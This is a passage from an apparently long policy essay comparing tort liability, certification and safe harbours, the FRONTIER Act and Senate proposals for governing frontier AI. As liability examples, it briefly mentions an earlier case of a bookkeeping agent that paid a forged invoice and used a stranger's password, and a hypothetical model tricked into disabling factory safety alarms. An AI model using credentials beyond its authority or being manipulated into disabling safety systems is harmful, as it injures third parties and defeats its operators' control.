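Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite view in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They judged the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated, by how well it fitted the way AI systems learn from data, and concluded that liability should be the main form of regulation.

The EU's draft AI Act required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer and colleagues objected that a company can identify errors only if it already knows the truth, and that accurate data go out of date as the world changes. They also doubted that people could supervise systems that produce far more results than anyone can check. The EU softened the data requirement before adopting the Act, and data now need to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

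Their alternative divides liability according to why the data went wrong and how often the system is updated. Exogenous problems arise independently of the provider and users, for example when a country changes the design of its licence plates. Endogenous problems come from people acting strategically, such as attackers who feed a system false data.

| Source of the problem | System deployed once, such as a licence-plate reader at a car park | System updated continuously, such as a chatbot |
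|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Developer is liable | Developer is liable |
| Endogenous | Deployer is liable | Developer and deployer are jointly liable |

The developer of the licence-plate reader would have to supply an update when the plates changed, but the car park would bear the loss if somebody drove in with a fake plate. For continuously updated systems, developer and deployer would share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer could not pass this duty on by contract. A deployer that adapted an open-source model would be liable first.

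The forged invoice that fooled the bookkeeping agent fits this scheme, since a forger supplied false data to a system that is presumably updated often. The developer and the bookkeeping company would share liability. The agent's use of a stranger's password is harder to place, because the password was correct. Many of the gravest dangers from frontier models also involve no faulty data, as when a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may want to prohibit some systems in advance, and their scheme would need that exception for frontier models.

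### Whether tort should be central

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) address the role of tort law most directly, calling it "important, albeit subsidiary". They would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to pick one. They argue that tort could help fill the gap until the United States has adequate regulation, and could support the regulator afterwards.

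They see several advantages in keeping tort even under a good regulator:

- Courts can consider new facts case by case, without waiting for an agency to update its rules.
- An industry would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one agency.
- The threat of damages adds to the cost of breaking a safety rule, which helps when a regulator is unlikely to detect the breach.
- A developer may take more care than the rules require, because meeting them doesn't guarantee that it will win in court.

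Their reasons for ranking tort second include harms too large for a company to pay for and the years a lawsuit can take. They add that election interference and damage to public information seldom cause injuries for which courts award money. Another reason is that, under liability, the developers most eager to release a model may be those that have most underestimated its danger. This resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

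Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Releasing any of them would earn its developer $8 million and do $10 million of expected harm, so none should be released. The developers estimate the harm at $4 million, $7 million, $10 million, $13 million and $16 million. Their average estimate is right, but the two most optimistic developers would release their models even if they expected to pay for all the harm. A regulator that required the same precautions of everyone would not depend on each developer's estimate, although it could make its own mistakes.

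Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, because the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A tax is the usual remedy for climate change, since every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks AI is different because nobody can say in advance how much risk a given decision adds, but people will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system.

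Weil also argues that developers facing full liability would adopt most worthwhile safety rules without being told to, so regulation would mainly add rules that were too strict or too lax. This assumes that developers can pay and can judge the risk correctly, and van der Merwe and his co-authors doubt both. Weil would address these doubts with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He answers the complaint that courts are slow by arguing that legislators could write the liability rules in advance, so that developers would respond to the damages they expected without waiting for a verdict.

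He allows for more regulation than his title suggests. Private companies may be unable to protect their models from a foreign government's hackers, so some security rules and government help may be necessary. Direct regulation of published weights may also be justified, because they can speed up the AI race and tort law does nothing about that. Tort also works poorly if developers can move abroad or if governments take over AI development. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, but he admits it may not be feasible.

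The two sides therefore agree that legislators should improve tort law and that some regulation is necessary. They disagree mainly about catastrophes. Van der Merwe and his co-authors have the stronger case there under current law, because the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would block much of Weil's proposal. Weil has the stronger case on harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace.

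### Disagreements about facts and about values

| Work | Basis of comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer | What legislatures, agencies and courts each do well | Agency certifies; courts treat uncertified systems more harshly |
| Tutt | Whether courts can trace harm and assign responsibility | Federal agency, with power to approve the most dangerous algorithms |
| Kretschmer and colleagues | Fit with how AI systems learn and change | Liability first, with a few outright bans |
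| Van der Merwe and colleagues | Adaptability, industry influence, and ability to handle very large harms | Regulation first, supported by tort |
| Weil | Whether developers pay for the risks they create | Strict liability first, with regulation to fill gaps |
| Salvador | Whether experiments can show that a model is safe | Approval before training and before deployment, for the largest projects |

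Some of these disagreements concern facts, and evidence could reduce them. Researchers could study how reliably tests predict what models do after release, how often victims can identify the model that harmed them, and whether developers change their plans when a lawsuit becomes more likely. Weil's proposal also depends on whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe, a factual question that nobody can answer yet.

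Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone agreed that a model would save thousands of lives through better medicine and had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They could still disagree about whether to release it. Tutt and Salvador would make the developer of a dangerous system prove that it was safe, while Weil would generally let the developer go ahead if it could bear the cost of the risk. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether paying for a risk justifies imposing it on people who never agreed to it.

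The dispute about innovation is partly about how many useful products strict liability would prevent, which is a question of fact, and partly about whether an injured stranger should go without compensation so that other people can have those products, which is a question of values. The same is true of election interference. Researchers can measure how far AI-generated messages change votes, but deciding which messages the law should restrict requires a view about free speech.

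### Certification in return for less liability

Scherer proposed a way to use an agency's expertise without letting it ban anything. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates an agency to set safety standards and certify AI systems that meet them.
2. A company decides whether to apply. It can sell an uncertified system.
3. If a certified system causes harm, the victim has to prove negligence.
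4. If an uncertified system causes harm, everyone who developed, sold or operated it is strictly liable, and the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them.
5. If a negligent company can't pay a victim of a certified system, the agency pays the rest from a fund, which gives it a reason not to certify carelessly.

An agency that wrongly refused a certificate would do less damage under Scherer's plan than under Tutt's or Salvador's, because the company could still sell its system and accept strict liability. But a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would lose little by skipping certification, and it could release the system that most needed checking. No legislature has adopted Scherer's plan.

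Ball's 2025 proposal would have private organisations certify developers, and it offers certified developers a greater benefit, a safe harbour from tort claims over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. A government body would license organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Developers could choose to join one, follow its standards and submit to its audits. The organisation could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

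Ball thinks tort law is too unpredictable to govern frontier AI by itself. Juries in fifty states would decide after an accident what reasonable care had required, and a developer can't control everything its customers do. Private organisations could revise technical standards faster than a legislature. The safe harbour would also give developers a reason to join voluntarily.

A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and could still be liable when a model caused harm that no customer intended. The safe harbour would probably not cover the bookkeeping agent's theft, since the shopkeeper had only asked it to pay a bill. Victims of deliberate misuse would be worse off, because the customer who misused the model may have no money or never be found.

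California considered a similar arrangement in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI systems. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for personal injury or property damage, though how much it helped changed from draft to draft. The bill stalled in committee in 2025 and apparently had not passed when the two-year legislative session ended in November 2026.

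### A developer certified in January

A safe harbour is most likely to cause trouble when developers learn of a danger that the standard doesn't cover. Suppose a developer earns its certificate in January. In April its staff discover that customers can trick the model into switching off safety alarms in factory software, a flaw the standard doesn't test for. In June a saboteur uses the trick, and an explosion injures dozens of workers.

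The result depends on how strong the protection is. Full immunity would prevent the workers from suing the developer. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would treat the developer as careful unless the workers proved otherwise, perhaps with staff messages from April. Victims normally have to prove negligence anyway, so the presumption changes little unless the statute also requires stronger evidence than usual. If compliance is only evidence of care, the jury considers the certificate along with the other evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts treat regulatory compliance this way unless a legislature tells them otherwise.

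To see how each rule affects the developer's decision in April, suppose the trick has a 10 per cent chance of leading to $100 million of harm, and a repair would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected harm. Suppose also that if the statute makes the presumption hard to overcome, the workers would win 30 per cent of the time when the developer had done nothing and 5 per cent when it had made the repair. If the certificate were only evidence, those figures would be 70 per cent and 10 per cent.

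| Effect of the certificate | What the repair saves the developer | Makes it if it costs $2m? | $4m? | $6m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Rebuttable presumption | $2.75m | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence of care | $6.5m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None, under strict liability | $5m | Yes | Yes | No |

The repair would prevent $5 million of harm, so it is worth making at $2 million or $4 million but not at $6 million. Full immunity removes the developer's reason to make it at any of these prices, while the presumption preserves some of that reason. Treating the certificate as mere evidence leads the developer to make the repair even at $6 million, because doing so also makes the developer much more likely to win in court. Ball's worry about unpredictable juries is therefore reasonable, although the remedy could easily do more harm than the problem. Under strict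 liability, the developer makes the repair only when it is worth the price, but this result depends on the example's assumptions that the developer can pay and that all the victims sue.

Ball's exception for recklessness might let the workers sue, since the developer knew about the trick for two months. But the exception would also make it safer for a developer not to investigate, because it would be harder to call the developer reckless if its staff had never looked.

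In the essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil makes a strong argument against safe harbours. Fixed rules are good at spreading practices that already work but poor at encouraging new ones. A developer that is immune once it meets a standard has little to gain from going further. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less opposed. They think conditional protection might be a reasonable compromise but warn that it could "ossify the development of safety practices". They firmly reject broad, unconditional immunity of the kind Section 230 gives websites.

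The history of American medical devices supports this caution, since safety improved where companies lost the protection that a weak review had given them. A legislature that still wanted a safe harbour could make it depend on what the developer currently knows. For example, the protection could lapse if the developer discovered a serious danger and didn't report it to its certifier within a week. Under that rule, the developer in the factory case would have lost its immunity well before June unless it had reported the trick.

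### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act uses private inspectors without offering developers a safe harbour. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces this approach to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in 2023. In their plan, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them.

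The bill has three tiers. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they followed it. In the top tier, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. King compares the auditor's task to checking whether a student has answered the essay question, and the verification organisation's to judging whether the argument is sound.

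For the top tier, the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives sets out these steps:

1. A new official in the Commerce Department licenses organisations that are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for assessing developers.
2. Each developer hires one and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the developer and the official at the same time, listing any weaknesses and how to correct them.
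4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the organisation then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the organisation must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
6. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

None of these steps requires permission to release a model. The organisation assesses the developer continuously, and only the Secretary can stop a model.

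The bill's standard contains a large value judgment. It treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Read literally, the bill would accept a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe ($20 billion of expected harm) but not a 6 per cent chance ($60 billion). Many people would reject a 2 per cent chance whatever the benefits. The bill would leave much of this judgment to a private company the developer chose.

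King expects competition to reward organisations that are fast and competent, but it could also reward lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the firms that rated them. An organisation assessing frontier developers might depend on a single client, because so few companies would be in the top tier.

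The bill tries to prevent leniency by revoking the organisation's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be adequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to carry out its recommendations. This gives the organisation a reason to be thorough, and perhaps to recommend every precaution it can think of. But victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue it, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. They could recover nothing from it for lost property.

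Developers would get no such immunity. The bill preserves laws that apply to everyone, according to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, so ordinary negligence claims should survive. A favourable report would presumably count as evidence of care, while an unfavourable one that the developer ignored could be very damaging in court.

The Secretary's emergency power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Once an order was issued, the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model, but it would have little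 effect on copies of published weights that other people already had.

An order under the bill would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June 2026, the order would have to describe the danger. It would also have to state the conditions for lifting the restriction. Officials might still turn to export controls by claiming a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

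King supports the bill but points out a gap in the top tier. The tier covers only developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a research company with nothing to sell could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape verification. He would include any developer that meets either test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written", described this one as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

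Despite the praise, the bill has not advanced. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lau and colleagues report that the debate over binding rules instead reached a stalemate in September, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

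### The Senate's duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a different combination, pairing a duty borrowed from tort law with a power to stop releases. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

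In ordinary tort law, a duty of care matters mainly after an injury, when a court asks whether the defendant met it. Under the Senate proposal described in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could, without waiting for an injury, demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products. This would avoid writing detailed technical rules into a statute, an approach similar to that of Schuett and his co-authors, who advise regulators to start from broad principles.

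A vague standard is a problem when a developer would have to satisfy it before releasing a product. A court deciding what was "reasonable" has an actual accident to consider, while the Secretary would have only test results and predictions. A mistake could keep a useful model off the market. Judges would also have to review technical evidence quickly, or a temporary block could last longer than the model's commercial life. The FRONTIER Act is more precise on these points because it limits its emergency power to imminent catastrophic risks and sets an end date for each order.

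It is unclear from the reports whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty. If they couldn't, the proposal would adopt tort law's standard but not its compensation for victims. The proposal would also prevent states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and a court might have to decide whether those laws included negligence claims. That decision would determine whether the federal duty supplemented state tort law or partly replaced it.

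As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. President Trump said the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules.

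By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as comprehensive. Once her party takes control of Congress, negotiations may start from her framework, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
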